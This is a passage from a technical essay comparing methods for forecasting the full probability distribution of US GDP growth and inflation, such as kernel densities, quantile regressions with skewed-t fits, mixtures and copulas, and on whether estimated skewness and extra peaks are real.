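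The kernel model also did better on the PITs. Their distribution was well inside the 5% confidence bands, and generally closer to uniform than those of the linear models, for both growth and the NFCI at one and four quarters ahead. The bands are only a rough guide, because the theory behind them assumes a rolling window of fixed length and the test used an expanding window.

In the Great Recession, the linear model with kernel-estimated errors still produced a single peak. It pools the errors from all quarters into one distribution, and the current state only shifts that distribution's centre. Every one-quarter forecast therefore has the same number of peaks as the pooled errors. At longer horizons, the model adds up independent errors, which usually makes the density smoother. The kernel model can produce a second peak only when credit is tight, because it changes the weights on past quarters,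 which changes the shape of the density.

Adrian and colleagues conclude that the extra peaks come from the nonlinear way shocks spread through the economy, not from non-Gaussian shocks. The comparison is evidence against shocks with a fixed non-Gaussian distribution, but it doesn't rule out a linear economy in which the distribution of shocks changes when credit tightens, as it does in models with changing volatility. Extra peaks also don't prove that there are multiple equilibria, as Adrian and colleagues acknowledge, because strong amplification of shocks can produce them in an economy with only one equilibrium.

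The test also gave the models better data than a forecaster would have had. Adrian and colleagues used final, revised figures because the NFCI as first published is available only for recent years. Statisticians revise GDP after its first release, and the NFCI standardizes each component using its mean and standard deviation over the whole sample, so the index's value for 1985 depends partly on what happened in 2008. Revised data also affect the four-quarter-ahead forecasts made in the crisis. Even with these data, the out-of-sample densities developed extra peaks one quarter later than the full-sample ones and did not predict how tight credit would become.

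## Do kernel densities forecast better than the alternatives?

The two linear autoregressions were weak benchmarks, because neither can change the shape of its density when credit tightens. Quantile regression can, and it has become a popular tool for measuring risks to growth. In tests on US growth, kernel densities have scored about as well as densities built from quantile regressions, or slightly worse. In simulations, kernel densities can recover a second peak that the most popular alternative misses, but a simple method of joining many quantile forecasts recovers it better.

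### Four quantiles and a skewed-t

The standard method comes from the same three economists who later built the joint kernel density of growth and credit. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2016), in *Vulnerable Growth*, used US data from 1973 to 2015 and worked in two steps. First they forecast the 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% quantiles of growth, each with its own regression on current growth and the NFCI:

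$$\hat Q_\tau(y_{t+k}\mid x_t)=x_t'\hat\beta_\tau,\qquad \hat\beta_\tau=\arg\min_\beta\sum_t\rho_\tau(y_{t+k}-x_t'\beta).$$

Here $x_t$ contains a constant and the two predictors. The penalty $\rho_\tau(e)$ is $\tau e$ if growth is above the line and $(1-\tau)|e|$ if it is below. For the 5% quantile, each point of error adds 0.05 to the penalty above the line and 0.95 below it. Raising the line slightly reduces the total penalty as long as fewer than one outcome in twenty lies below it, so the line that minimizes the total has about 5% of outcomes beneath it.

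In the second step they look for the skewed-t distribution whose own quantiles come closest to the four forecasts. With $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$, its density is

$$f(y;\mu,\sigma,\alpha,\nu)=\frac2\sigma\,t(z;\nu)\;T\!\left(\alpha z\sqrt{\frac{\nu+1}{\nu+z^2}};\,\nu+1\right),$$

where $t$ and $T$ are the density and distribution function of Student's t. The parameter $\alpha$ tilts the curve to one side, and $\nu$, the degrees of freedom, sets the thickness of the tails. When $\alpha=0$ the curve is an ordinary Student-t. Four parameters are usually enough for the curve to pass through all four forecasts.

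No forecast quantile lies below the 5% level, so the estimated chance of a one-in-a-hundred slump depends on the formula and on the spacing of the four quantiles. For a symmetric curve, the ratio of the distance between the outer two quantiles to the distance between the inner two determines how thick the tails are. This ratio is 2.44 for a Gaussian, 2.77 for a Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom and 3.08 for one with 3. In a sample of 100 independent Gaussian values, the ratio has a standard error of about 0.3, so thin tails can look fat by chance. In roughly 7% of such samples, the ratio would imply 4 degrees of freedom or fewer, for which the kurtosis is infinite.

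The main finding was that the lower quantiles of growth fall sharply when credit tightens, while the upper ones barely move. Tighter credit lowers the median and widens the distribution. These changes add up in the lower tail and roughly cancel in the upper one. Current growth helped forecast the median but not the tails. The fitted densities were skewed to the left in recessions and closer to symmetric in expansions. Even so, most of the movement came from the location and scale parameters, while the asymmetry and tail thickness parameters were relatively stable.

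To check that the finding did not depend on straight lines or the skewed-t, Adrian and colleagues also estimated the distribution of next quarter's growth with a kernel. They used the similarity weights $w_t(x)$ of the conditional estimator described earlier, but smoothed the distribution function instead of the density:

$$\hat F(y\mid x)=\sum_t w_t(x)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{y-y_{t+1}}{h_y}\right),$$

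where $\Phi$ is the Gaussian distribution function. Cross-validation set a separate bandwidth for growth and for each predictor. The kernel estimate also had a stable upper tail and a moving lower one, but the lower tail moved more smoothly. They attribute this to the wide bandwidths needed to stop such a flexible model from overfitting.

The kernel's out-of-sample scores were somewhat lower than those of the two-step method. The online appendix to *Vulnerable Growth* plots these scores quarter by quarter against those of a quantile regression on growth alone, but reports no averages or formal tests.

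One likely reason for the lower scores is that a kernel estimate uses less of the data. A quantile regression estimates each line from the whole sample, so mild tightenings of credit help to determine the forecast for a severe one. A kernel estimate relies on quarters that resemble the present, and the earlier example had only 16 effective quarters when one predictor was two standard deviations from its average. The quantile regression is more precise because it assumes a straight line. If the 5% quantile drops faster once credit tightens past some threshold, the line will be wrong in a crisis, while a kernel estimate could follow the bend if it had enough data.

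### Joining many quantile forecasts

A forecaster can keep the quantile regressions without fitting a skewed-t distribution. Gaglianone and Lima (2012), in *Constructing Density Forecasts from Quantile Regressions*, did this for US unemployment using survey forecasts, and assumed no parametric form for the density. Their specification tests indicated that the method approximated the true conditional density correctly. Passing such tests shows that a density is consistent with the data, but another density could also pass and forecast better.

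A forecaster who has many quantile forecasts instead of four can treat them as data and smooth them with a kernel. Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2024), in *Constructing density forecasts from quantile regressions*, describe a Bayesian version that Korobilis published in 2017. He forecast 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95% in steps of five percentage points. Each Bayesian regression produced many draws of its quantile forecast, and Korobilis pooled the draws from all 19 and smoothed them with a kernel.

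Pooling gives all 19 quantile levels the same weight, which works reasonably well in the middle of the distribution. But no forecast in the pool represents the 10% of outcomes beyond the outermost levels. If growth were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and all 19 forecasts were exactly right, the forecasts would have a standard deviation of only 0.86. Kernel smoothing and uncertainty about the coefficients add some spread, but the amount does not depend on how thick the true tails are.

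Mitchell and colleagues propose to join neighbouring points of the distribution function with straight lines. Between the quantile forecasts at levels $\tau_j$ and $\tau_{j+1}$, the density is then constant:

$$\hat f(y\mid x)=\frac{\tau_{j+1}-\tau_j}{\hat Q_{\tau_{j+1}}(x)-\hat Q_{\tau_j}(x)}.$$

The density is high where neighbouring quantile forecasts are close together, so it can have several peaks. Suppose the forecasts at the 25%, 35%, 65% and 75% levels are growth of −1%, −0.5%, 2.5% and 3%. The density is 0.20 between −1% and −0.5%, 0.10 between −0.5% and 2.5%, and 0.20 between 2.5% and 3%. The 25% and 75% forecasts alone would show that half the probability lies between −1% and 3%, but not that the density dips in the middle. A skewed-t would also miss the dip, because it has only one peak.

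Separate regressions can also produce quantile forecasts in the wrong order. If the 5% forecast is $-1-2.5z$ and the 25% forecast is $0.2-z$, where $z$ is the NFCI, the 5% forecast is higher whenever $z$ is below −0.8. Mitchell and colleagues sort the forecasts into ascending order when this happens. A kernel estimate never has this problem, because it averages proper distributions with positive weights.

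They assume Gaussian tails beyond the outermost quantile forecasts and fit each tail to the last two forecasts on its side. If the 5% and 10% quantiles are −5% and −3.5%, the chance of growth below −8% is 0.9%. If the 10% quantile is −4% instead, the chance is 0.3%. Using Student-t or extreme-value tails instead made little difference to their results for US growth.

### Five known shapes

Mitchell and colleagues tested the methods on samples of 100 and 1,000 independent values from five known distributions. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected loss in log score and is zero for a perfect estimate. The samples had no predictors, so the test only measures how well each method recovers a fixed density.

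In each cell below, the first number is for 100 values and the second for 1,000. "Pooled quantiles" is the Bayesian method with equal weights.

| True shape | Kernel | Skewed-t | Straight lines | Pooled quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.00 | 0.02, 0.00 | 0.12, 0.06 |
| Skewed to the left | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.03, 0.00 | 0.02, 0.00 | 0.10, 0.12 |
| Skewed with high kurtosis | 0.12, 0.05 | 0.03, 0.00 | 0.02, 0.00 | 0.10, 0.05 |
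| Two peaks | 0.11, 0.03 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.03, 0.00 | 0.13, 0.08 |
| Three peaks | 0.21, 0.09 | 0.26, 0.25 | 0.05, 0.03 | 0.14, 0.06 |

When the true density has two peaks, more data do not help the skewed-t, because a skewed-t has only one. The kernel's error falls from 0.11 to 0.03 with more data, but the straight-line method is more accurate at both sample sizes.

Oversmoothing could account for nearly all of the kernel's error in the two-peak case. The peaks are Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.2, centred one unit apart. With 100 values, Silverman's simple rule gives a bandwidth of 0.22, which is wider than the peaks. Smoothing the true density by that amount, with no sampling error, produces a distance of about 0.12. With 1,000 values, the same calculation gives 0.03. Both distances are close to those reported. Halving the bandwidth for 100 values would reduce the oversmoothing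 error to about 0.015, but increase sampling noise. A forecaster who suspects two peaks should try narrower bandwidths before rejecting the kernel.

For the skewed distribution with high kurtosis, which is a skewed-t with 5 degrees of freedom, the thin outer tails of a Gaussian kernel are a more likely cause. Fitting a skewed-t also has an advantage in both skewed cases, because the true distributions belong to the skewed-t family.

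With 100 values, the kernel's estimates of skewness and kurtosis had smaller mean squared errors than the straight-line method's for all three single-peaked shapes, but its estimates of the variance had larger ones. The shrinkage from smoothing also reduces the noise in a short sample. In some samples, the fitted skewed-t had so few degrees of freedom that its higher moments were infinite.

The straight-line method was much less accurate with only four quantiles. Using 99 also reduced its accuracy because the outermost regressions then depend on very few observations. With 19 or more quantiles, a formal test detected the extra peaks in over 90% of samples from the two- and three-peak distributions, even with only 25 observations. False peaks in the single-peaked distributions were a problem with 25 observations but became rare above 50, and a forecast for a credit crisis may rest on less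 information than 50 observations provide.

### Ninety-two quarters of US growth

Mitchell and colleagues tested the methods on real data, using the same data and predictors as *Vulnerable Growth*. They forecast US growth from 1993 to 2015, re-estimating each model every quarter on all earlier data. The skewed-t had an average log score of −2.24 and a CRPS of 1.27 one quarter ahead, and −2.02 and 0.98 one year ahead. The table compares the other methods with the skewed-t.

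| Method | Log score, one quarter | CRPS, one quarter | Log score, one year | CRPS, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | −0.03 | 3% worse | −0.09 | 4% worse |
| Straight lines | −0.23 | 1% better | −0.03 | 1% better |
| Straight lines, coefficients pulled towards zero | +0.01 | 2% better | +0.01 | 2% better |
| Pooled quantiles | −0.81 | 2% better | −1.27 | 1% better |

None of the differences in average score was statistically significant, but they may still matter. If outcomes are Gaussian, making the density almost 40% too wide, or misplacing its centre by a quarter of a standard deviation, raises the CRPS by only 3%. The test period is too short to establish an error of that size.

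The log scores depend heavily on the financial crisis. One quarter ahead, the kernel's log score is higher than the basic straight-line method's by 0.20 per forecast, or about 18 points over 92 quarters. A few extreme outcomes could account for the whole lead. Mitchell and colleagues prefer the CRPS because it is less sensitive to rare large errors. Pooled quantiles had a good CRPS but very poor log scores, as one would expect of a method that gives too little probability to extreme outcomes.

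The skewed-t's PITs also failed a calibration test at both horizons, while those of the straight-line method with shrunken coefficients were closer to uniform. The skewed-t's estimates of skewness and kurtosis depend on the range of growth over which the original program evaluates the density, −15% to 10%. Without that limit, Mitchell and colleagues obtained much more extreme values.

In their full-sample estimates, the skewed-t and straight-line densities gave similar figures for average growth in the worst 5% of cases, and the lower tail of both moved with credit conditions. But in 2008 the straight-line and kernel densities had several peaks, while the skewed-t density had a single lopsided one. The extra peaks were fainter out of sample.

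Average scores are poor at detecting such peaks because the peaks are rare and short-lived. Suppose the true density had two peaks in 6 of the 92 quarters, and a skewed-t lost 0.30 in each of those quarters, as it did in the simulations. Its average log score over all 92 quarters would be only 0.02 lower. A forecaster therefore cannot use these scores to choose between one peak and two, even though the choice would matter a great deal to a central bank in those six quarters.

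### Flexible means and flexible errors

Several newer models also allow skewness, fat tails or extra peaks. The studies discussed here tested them against other time-series models but not against a kernel density, so they give only indirect evidence about how a kernel would rank.

Clark, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting US Inflation Using Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, allowed flexibility separately in expected inflation and in the errors. For expected inflation they used a Gaussian process, which assumes that quarters with similar predictors have similar expected inflation but doesn't require a linear relationship. For the errors they used a Dirichlet process mixture of Gaussians, one of the Bayesian kernel mixtures mentioned earlier. The mixture resembles a kernel density of past errors, except that many errors can share one bump and the bumps can differ in width.

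The forecasts are of consumer price inflation from 1980 to 2021 and use 29 predictors. In the benchmark model, inflation has a slowly drifting trend and volatility that changes over time. The table shows the gain in average log score over that benchmark.

| Expected inflation | Errors | One quarter ahead | One year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Gaussian, constant variance | 0.11 | −0.24 |
| Linear | Flexible shape | 0.14 | −0.32 |
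| Linear | Gaussian, changing variance | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Gaussian process | Gaussian, constant variance | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Gaussian process | Flexible shape | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian process | Gaussian, changing variance | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian process | Flexible shape, changing variance | 0.33 | 0.25 |

A gain of 0.33 means that the density at the actual outcome was typically 39% higher. Most of the gain came from letting expected inflation depend nonlinearly on the predictors and from letting the variance change. The flexible shape contributed almost nothing. Seven pandemic quarters account for only about a tenth of the gain one quarter ahead and a fifth one year ahead.

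This suggests that smoothing the errors of a linear model may bring little benefit, at least for inflation. It is weaker evidence about conditional kernel densities, because Clark and colleagues assume that the errors change in volatility but keep the same shape from quarter to quarter. One quarter ahead, their Gaussian process models forecast the low quantiles 10–20% better than the benchmark but the high quantiles up to 20% worse, although most of the models beat the benchmark in the upper tail after 2011.

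### Mixtures that move with the economy

Schröder (2024), in *Mixing it up*, lets the shape itself depend on the predictors. His density for US inflation is a sum of up to five Gaussians:

$$f(y\mid x)=\sum_{c=1}^{5}w_c(x)\,\phi(y;\,x'\beta_c,\,\sigma_c^2).$$

A conditional kernel density is also a weighted sum of Gaussians, but it has one for each past quarter, all equally wide and centred on observed outcomes. The five Gaussians in Schröder's model can have different widths, and their centres are linear functions of the predictors, so the model can place a peak where no past outcome lies. A series of logistic regressions determines the weights. With a dozen coefficients in each equation, the model has over 100 parameters, while the first forecast uses only 91 quarters of data, so the model depends on prior distributions that pull unneeded coefficients towards zero.

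Schröder forecast inflation up to 12 quarters ahead, with forecasts starting in the late 1990s, and tested whether the PITs were uniform. The mixture was the only one of seven models to pass all three tests at every horizon he reports. A quantile regression failed all of them at every horizon. However, the mixture's PITs were correlated over time at some horizons, and their distribution was unstable at 12 quarters. Schröder describes the CRPS ranking as "more mixed", with the mixture ahead of most rivals, particularly at longer horizons.

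The model can also produce a second peak. Its forecast for the second quarter of 2023, made with data from a year earlier, had one near 10% inflation. A quarter later, when food and energy prices had eased, the second peak was gone.

### Copulas and neural networks

A copula model separates the shape of each variable's distribution from the links between variables. Zito and Kowal (2025), in *A dynamic copula model for probabilistic forecasting of non-Gaussian multivariate time series*, convert each series to a Gaussian scale, forecast all the series together on that scale, and convert the results back:

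$$y_{t,i}=F_i^{-1}\bigl(\Phi(z_{t,i})\bigr).$$

Here $F_i$ is the long-run distribution of series $i$, and $z_{t,i}$ is the series' Gaussian counterpart. $F_i$ can have any shape, so a forecast that is symmetric on the Gaussian scale can become skewed when converted back to the original scale. The amount of skew depends on where the forecast is centred.

This model needs no bandwidth, but it assumes that dependence between variables and over time is Gaussian once each variable's marginal distribution is accounted for. Under that assumption, the most extreme values of two series are almost independent unless the series are perfectly correlated. The model could therefore understate the chance that growth collapses just as credit freezes. A joint kernel density does not require this assumption, but there are few crises from which to estimate that chance.

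Zito and Kowal forecast 14 US series one quarter ahead for 1985–2014, using the data available at the time. Their copula had the lowest CRPS for eight series and tied for the lowest on another. For GDP growth it scored 1.37, against 1.39 for a dynamic linear model with Gaussian errors. The gap was wider for inflation in the GDP price index, at 0.66 against 0.83. The third model, a Bayesian vector autoregression, was a poor benchmark, with 95% intervals for growth that averaged 97 percentage points wide and a CRPS of 5.68. The copula's point forecasts of growth were worse than the dynamic linear model's, with a mean squared error of 6.3 against 4.6, so its small lead on CRPS must come from the spread or shape of its densities.

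In *Learning Probability Distributions in Macroeconomics and Finance*, Baruník and Hanus (2022) use a neural network with 216 predictors, far more than a kernel could handle. The network estimates the probability that the outcome will fall below each of 19 thresholds taken from past data. Training penalizes probabilities that fall as the threshold rises, and a smooth curve joins the 19 points. The network can learn relationships of almost any form, but it has many parameters to fit to a few decades of quarterly data, and the thresholds provide little information about outcomes worse than those in the training sample.

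One test compared the network with a Bayesian vector autoregression on growth, inflation and unemployment, at five quantile levels and six horizons. The network was significantly better in 12 of the 90 comparisons and significantly worse in one. Six of the 12 were for the 90% quantile of inflation, possibly because the benchmark's densities were too wide for a period of low inflation. For the 10% quantile of growth, the two models did not differ significantly at any horizon. The test covered only 25 quarters, ending in 2019, and none of them fell in a US recession.

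## Is the asymmetry in the economy or in the estimate?

Flexible densities have rarely beaten simpler ones by a clear margin, perhaps because the true densities of growth and inflation are close to symmetric most of the time. A few unusual quarters could then produce most of the skewness and extra peaks that forecasters estimate. The evidence for US growth largely supports this view. Its measured skewness is within sampling error of zero, and changes in volatility account for much of its fat tails. The case for real asymmetry is stronger for credit conditions than for growth.

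### How precisely can skewness be measured?

Even a symmetric economy produces lopsided samples. With $T$ independent Gaussian observations, the standard errors are approximately

$$\text{SE(skewness)}=\sqrt{\frac6T},\qquad \text{SE(kurtosis)}=\sqrt{\frac{24}{T}}.$$

To see where the 6 comes from, let $z$ be a standardised observation. Because the forecaster estimates the mean from the same sample, each observation in effect adds $z^3-3z$ to the skewness estimate. This term has variance $E(z^6)-6E(z^4)+9E(z^2)=15-18+9=6$. For kurtosis, each observation adds $z^4-6z^2+3$, which has variance 24.

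Adrian and colleagues estimated their joint density from 185 quarters of data, or about 46 separate years. With 46 independent observations, the standard error is 0.36 for skewness and 0.72 for kurtosis. With 185, the standard errors are 0.18 and 0.36. About one in twenty 46-year samples from a Gaussian economy would have skewness beyond ±0.7, more than half the true skewness of the two-regime economy.

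Dependence between quarters makes the estimates less precise. If the series is Gaussian and $\rho_j$ is the correlation between values $j$ quarters apart, the variances become

$$\frac6T\Bigl(1+2\sum_{j\ge1}\rho_j^3\Bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{24}{T}\Bigl(1+2\sum_{j\ge1}\rho_j^4\Bigr).$$

Autocorrelation affects the standard error of skewness through its cube, so a correlation of 0.35 between neighbouring quarters raises the standard error by only 4%. A correlation of 0.9 multiplies it by about 2.5, to 0.45 with 185 quarters. For overlapping four-quarter growth rates, 182 observations give an estimate of skewness about as precise as one from 86 independent observations.

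Fat tails can matter even more. A Student-t with 10 degrees of freedom is symmetric and has an excess kurtosis of only 1, but with 185 independent quarters its standard error of skewness is 0.37, twice that of a normal distribution. With 6 or fewer degrees of freedom the formula gives an infinite standard error, and with 3 or fewer the skewness itself is undefined. Mitchell and Weale estimated 2.4 degrees of freedom for UK growth errors before the pandemic.

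Several tests allow for dependence. Lobato and Velasco, in *A Simple Test of Normality for Time Series*, estimate the corrected standard errors from the sample autocorrelations, so the user doesn't have to choose a smoothing parameter. Bai and Ng (2005), in *Tests for Skewness, Kurtosis, and Normality for Time Series Data*, use the long-run variance, which includes the covariances between quarters. In their simulations, the tests for symmetry and normality worked well, but the test for kurtosis was almost meaningless unless the tails were thin.

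Whether US growth looks skewed depends on the choice of standard error. In *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, the working-paper version of the study cited earlier, Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2022) applied the Bai–Ng tests to quarterly GDP growth. The table compares their results with those from the simple formula for independent Gaussian data. A value more than 1.96 standard errors from zero is significant at the 5% level.

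| Sample | Skewness | Distance from 0, simple formula | Distance from 0, Bai–Ng | Kurtosis | Distance from 3, Bai–Ng |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–2019 | −0.37 | −2.1 | −0.8 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| 1985–2019 | −1.29 | −6.3 | −1.1 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| 1972–2021 | −2.49 | −14.4 | −1.1 | 36.1 | 1.1 |

Skewness is significant in every sample under the simple formula but in none under the Bai–Ng test. For 1985–2019, the Bai–Ng statistic implies a standard error of about 1.1, more than five times the one from the simple formula. The only significant kurtosis result comes from the test that Bai and Ng trust least. Carriero and colleagues note that another group, using a bootstrap, found a similar amount of skewness to be significant, so the question remains open.

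A rejection of normality can also have a simpler cause than skewed or fat-tailed shocks, namely a change in volatility. Amengual, Sentana and Almuzara (2017), in *Normality Tests for Latent Variables*, combined the expenditure and income measures of US output and rejected normality when the sample extended beyond the Great Moderation, the calm decades before the 2008 crisis. Suppose growth is Gaussian in every quarter, but its standard deviation is twice as high in one half of the sample as in the other. The pooled data then have a kurtosis of 4.1, which with 185 quarters is three simple standard errors above the Gaussian value of 3.

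### Testing for a second peak

The number of peaks must be tested separately from symmetry, because a symmetric density can have two peaks. Silverman's test uses the fact that widening a Gaussian kernel never adds a peak to the estimate.

1. Find the critical bandwidth, the narrowest one at which the kernel estimate has a single peak.
2. Draw many artificial samples of the same size from that single-peaked estimate, rescaled to have the variance of the data.
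3. Find the critical bandwidth of each artificial sample. The p-value is the share of samples whose critical bandwidth is larger than the one in step 1.

The critical bandwidth for the eight forecast errors is about 1.04. The isolated error of −4.0 raises it just as a true second regime would. But many of the artificial samples also contain isolated values, so the test partly accounts for a single outlier.

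The Hartigan dip test needs no bandwidth. It measures the largest vertical gap between the sample's distribution function and that of the closest distribution with only one peak. The usual p-value compares this gap with those in samples from a uniform distribution. The test has little power to detect a second peak formed by rare slumps. If slumps have a 5% probability and lie far from all other outcomes, the true dip is at most 0.025. Samples of 185 uniform values often have a dip of about that size by chance.

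Neither test suits the claim that the distribution of growth has two peaks only when credit is tight. Both assume independent draws from one fixed distribution, and pooling all the data would mix the few quarters of tight credit with many calm ones. A forecaster could instead test thousands of simulated draws from the density estimated for late 2008. If that density had two peaks, the test would almost certainly detect them with enough draws. The result would confirm the shape of the estimate but not show whether another history of the same economy would have produced the same shape.

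### Symmetric densities that move

Adrian and colleagues found that the lower quantiles of growth move much more than the upper ones. A Gaussian density produces the same pattern if its mean falls when its variance rises, as explained in the discussion of longer horizons. Carriero and colleagues tested whether these shifts in mean and variance are enough to explain the US data.

They compared quantile regression with two vector autoregressions containing GDP growth, unemployment, inflation, the federal funds rate and the NFCI. In the first autoregression, volatility changes over time but shocks are symmetric, so the one-quarter-ahead density is symmetric. In the second, a common volatility factor also enters the equations for growth and the other variables, so the density can be skewed.

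For each forecast, they calculated average growth in the worst 5% of the density and in the best 5%. The table shows the standard deviation over time of the worst-5% average divided by that of the best-5% average. A ratio above 1 means downside risk moved more than upside risk.

| Model | One quarter, full-sample estimates | One year, full-sample estimates | One quarter, out of sample | One year, out of sample |
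|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Changing volatility, symmetric shocks | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Volatility also affects the level | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With full-sample estimates, the symmetric model reproduced most of the pattern. The model does not force volatility to rise when growth falls, but in the estimates the two had a correlation of −0.26. Out of sample, the pattern mostly disappeared, even for quantile regression one quarter ahead, partly because the out-of-sample forecasts start in 1985 and miss the recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s.

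Forecast accuracy did not settle the question either. In 1985–2019, the symmetric model's 5% quantile forecasts were 14% less accurate than those of quantile regression one quarter ahead and 2% less accurate one year ahead, but neither difference was significant. On a version of the CRPS that emphasises the lower tail, the symmetric model was 1–2% better. Its 95% quantile forecasts were 9% better one quarter ahead and 12% better one year ahead, and both differences were significant.

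The second model is more informative about skewness because it can produce skewed densities. Carriero and colleagues tested its simulated draws for symmetry at each forecast date. A 5% test would reject symmetry about 5% of the time even if the density were symmetric.

| Variable | Symmetry rejected, one quarter ahead | Symmetry rejected, one year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 7% | 19% |
| Unemployment | 10% | 28% |
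| Inflation | 37% | 53% |
| Federal funds rate | 62% | 62% |
| NFCI | 90% or more | 90% or more |

The model's estimates show almost no skewness in next quarter's growth but a great deal in credit conditions. This fits with the extra peaks in the joint kernel density, which depend on including the NFCI. Estimated skewness is greater at the longer horizon, as expected when volatility and average growth move together. In simulations where the true density was strongly skewed, this model forecast the tails better than either rival, so it should be able to capture strong asymmetry in growth if it exists.

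Changing volatility also accounts for most of the fat tails. For 1972–2019, the growth residuals of the symmetric model had a kurtosis of 6.6. After Carriero and colleagues divided each residual by its estimated volatility, the kurtosis was 2.9, slightly below the Gaussian value of 3. This somewhat overstates how well the model explains the fat tails, because a large residual raises the volatility estimated for its own quarter. The model's actual forecast errors for 1985–2019 had a kurtosis of 3.4 one quarter ahead and 4.8 one year ahead, with skewness of −0.2 and −0.7. None of these four figures differed significantly from its Gaussian value.

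### Can the data show the shape changing?

Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020), in *When is Growth at Risk?*, took a more direct approach and measured how uncertain the estimated moments are at each date. They assumed that next quarter's US growth follows a skewed-t distribution. Its location, scale and asymmetry each depended on current growth, a global factor and a financial factor, while its tail thickness was constant. The global factor summarised movements common to a large set of real and financial variables. The financial factor summarised the remaining common movements among the financial variables.

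A 90% credible band is the range that contains a parameter with 90% probability, given the data and the prior. With data from 1975 to 2019, this band was narrow for the mean but wide for the standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis. The standard deviation was most uncertain when it seemed to move most. The estimated probability of a contraction was fairly precise. It varied a lot, but almost entirely because the mean moved. The probability of growth below its own mean, which would change if the asymmetry changed, hardly varied.

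The data did not establish whether the average skew was positive or negative. One set of plausible parameters combined a low centre with positive skewness, and another combined a high centre with negative skewness. The first set disappeared when Plagborg-Møller and colleagues dropped the data from before 1980, because the ambiguity came from 1975–1979, when growth was erratic and positively skewed.

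Data from other countries could in principle include more crises. The study covered 13 advanced economies, with a total of 99 country-years of banking crisis from 1980 to 2016. In the 11 countries for which the skewed-t estimation worked, growth was usually skewed, but the direction varied by country. The average asymmetry parameter was negative in the United States, Germany, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands and positive in Australia, Belgium, Canada, Italy, Sweden and the United Kingdom. No predictor had an economically important effect on skewness in more than a few countries. Tails were at most moderately fat, with estimated degrees of freedom of about 21 in the United States and 7 in the United Kingdom.

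The out-of-sample forecasts were no more encouraging. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues used the two-step method of *Vulnerable Growth* with three sets of predictors: growth alone, growth with the global factor, and growth with both the global and financial factors. None of the models gave much warning of the 2008 recession. The forecast variance of the model with the global factor rose several quarters late, and skewness and kurtosis moved without any clear relation to recessions. Adding the financial factor made almost no difference to the log score one quarter ahead and improved it very slightly one year ahead.

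These results are strong evidence that forecasters cannot measure changing skewness well, but they do not show that skewness is constant. They are weaker evidence about extra peaks, because a skewed-t has only one peak whatever the data. The global factor also contains much of the information in credit spreads, so the density could change shape when credit tightens even if the separate financial factor plays a negligible role.

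### Gaussian pools and survey forecasters

If Gaussian densities were badly wrong, they should fail calibration tests. *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation* (Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2014) ran such tests on a wide range of models. Many were regressions on a single predictor, re-estimated on a rolling window and given Gaussian densities. Most failed at least one test. Pooled forecasts did much better, particularly the equal-weighted average for growth one year ahead and, for inflation one quarter ahead, an average weighted by each model's probability given the data.

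Some of the tests are blind to skewness, however. Several start by converting each PIT $u$ to

$$z=\Phi^{-1}(u),$$

which should be a standard Gaussian if the forecast density is correct. One common test, due to Berkowitz, then checks only the mean, the variance and the correlation between successive values. A skewed $z$ with mean 0 and variance 1 could pass. The Doornik–Hansen test looks at skewness and kurtosis, and it rejected the equal-weighted average for growth one quarter ahead and the probability-weighted average for inflation one year ahead. Rossi and Sekhposyan therefore show that pooling removes many of the faults of single-model Gaussian densities, but they leave some evidence of non-Gaussian shape.

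Many individual forecasters in the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters would have scored better if they had reported densities with a larger variance. Differences in skewness or tail probability rarely affected their scores. This could mean that the outcomes have little skewness, or that forecasters cannot predict when it will appear.

### Evidence that some of it is real

The joint kernel density and the straight-line density of Mitchell and colleagues, which needs no bandwidth, both had several peaks in 2008. But both relied on the same few episodes of tight credit, so if 2008 was an unusual draw from a single-peaked distribution, both would have shown false extra peaks.

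Surveys provide evidence that does not come from a time-series model. Ganics and colleagues combined professional forecasters' densities for the current and the next calendar year into a density for growth over four quarters. They chose the weights that made past PITs as close to uniform as possible. In the second quarter of 2009, the combined density had two clear peaks, one of them very close to actual growth. A vector autoregression and two methods based on past forecast errors each gave a density with a single peak.

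Ganics and colleagues acknowledge that combining the current-year and next-year densities can itself create the second peak. Suppose forecasters expect growth of −3% this year and 2% next year, each with a standard deviation of 1 point and independent errors. Growth over four quarters split evenly between the two years would be roughly the average, −0.5%. An equal mixture of the two densities has peaks near −3% and 2%, and its height at −0.5% is 0.02, compared with 0.56 for the density of the average. Ganics and colleagues warn that forecasters asked directly about the next four quarters might not have reported two peaks. They also describe such peaks as rare and short-lived, with little effect on average performance.

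The calendar-year densities are cleaner evidence because they don't mix years. From 1981 to 2020, the growth densities were mostly skewed left and the inflation densities mostly skewed right. But each density is an average of many forecasters' answers, so a few pessimists can skew it even if every individual density is symmetric. On average, Ganics and colleagues gained little from fitting a skewed-t instead of a Gaussian to these densities, although the skewed-t fitted better in the Great Recession.

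Another reply is to model skewness as changing gradually, as in the score-driven models by Delle Monache, De Polis and Petrella that Carriero and colleagues cite. After each quarter, such a model moves its parameters in the direction that would have raised the log density of the latest outcome. A run of unexpectedly bad quarters can therefore make the next density more negatively skewed, and the model needs neither a kernel nor an assumed threshold for credit. Sample size is again a problem. If a model's memory is equivalent to 20 independent Gaussian quarters, its skewness estimate has a standard error of about 0.55, so even sizeable swings could be noise.

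### Why average scores miss rare gains

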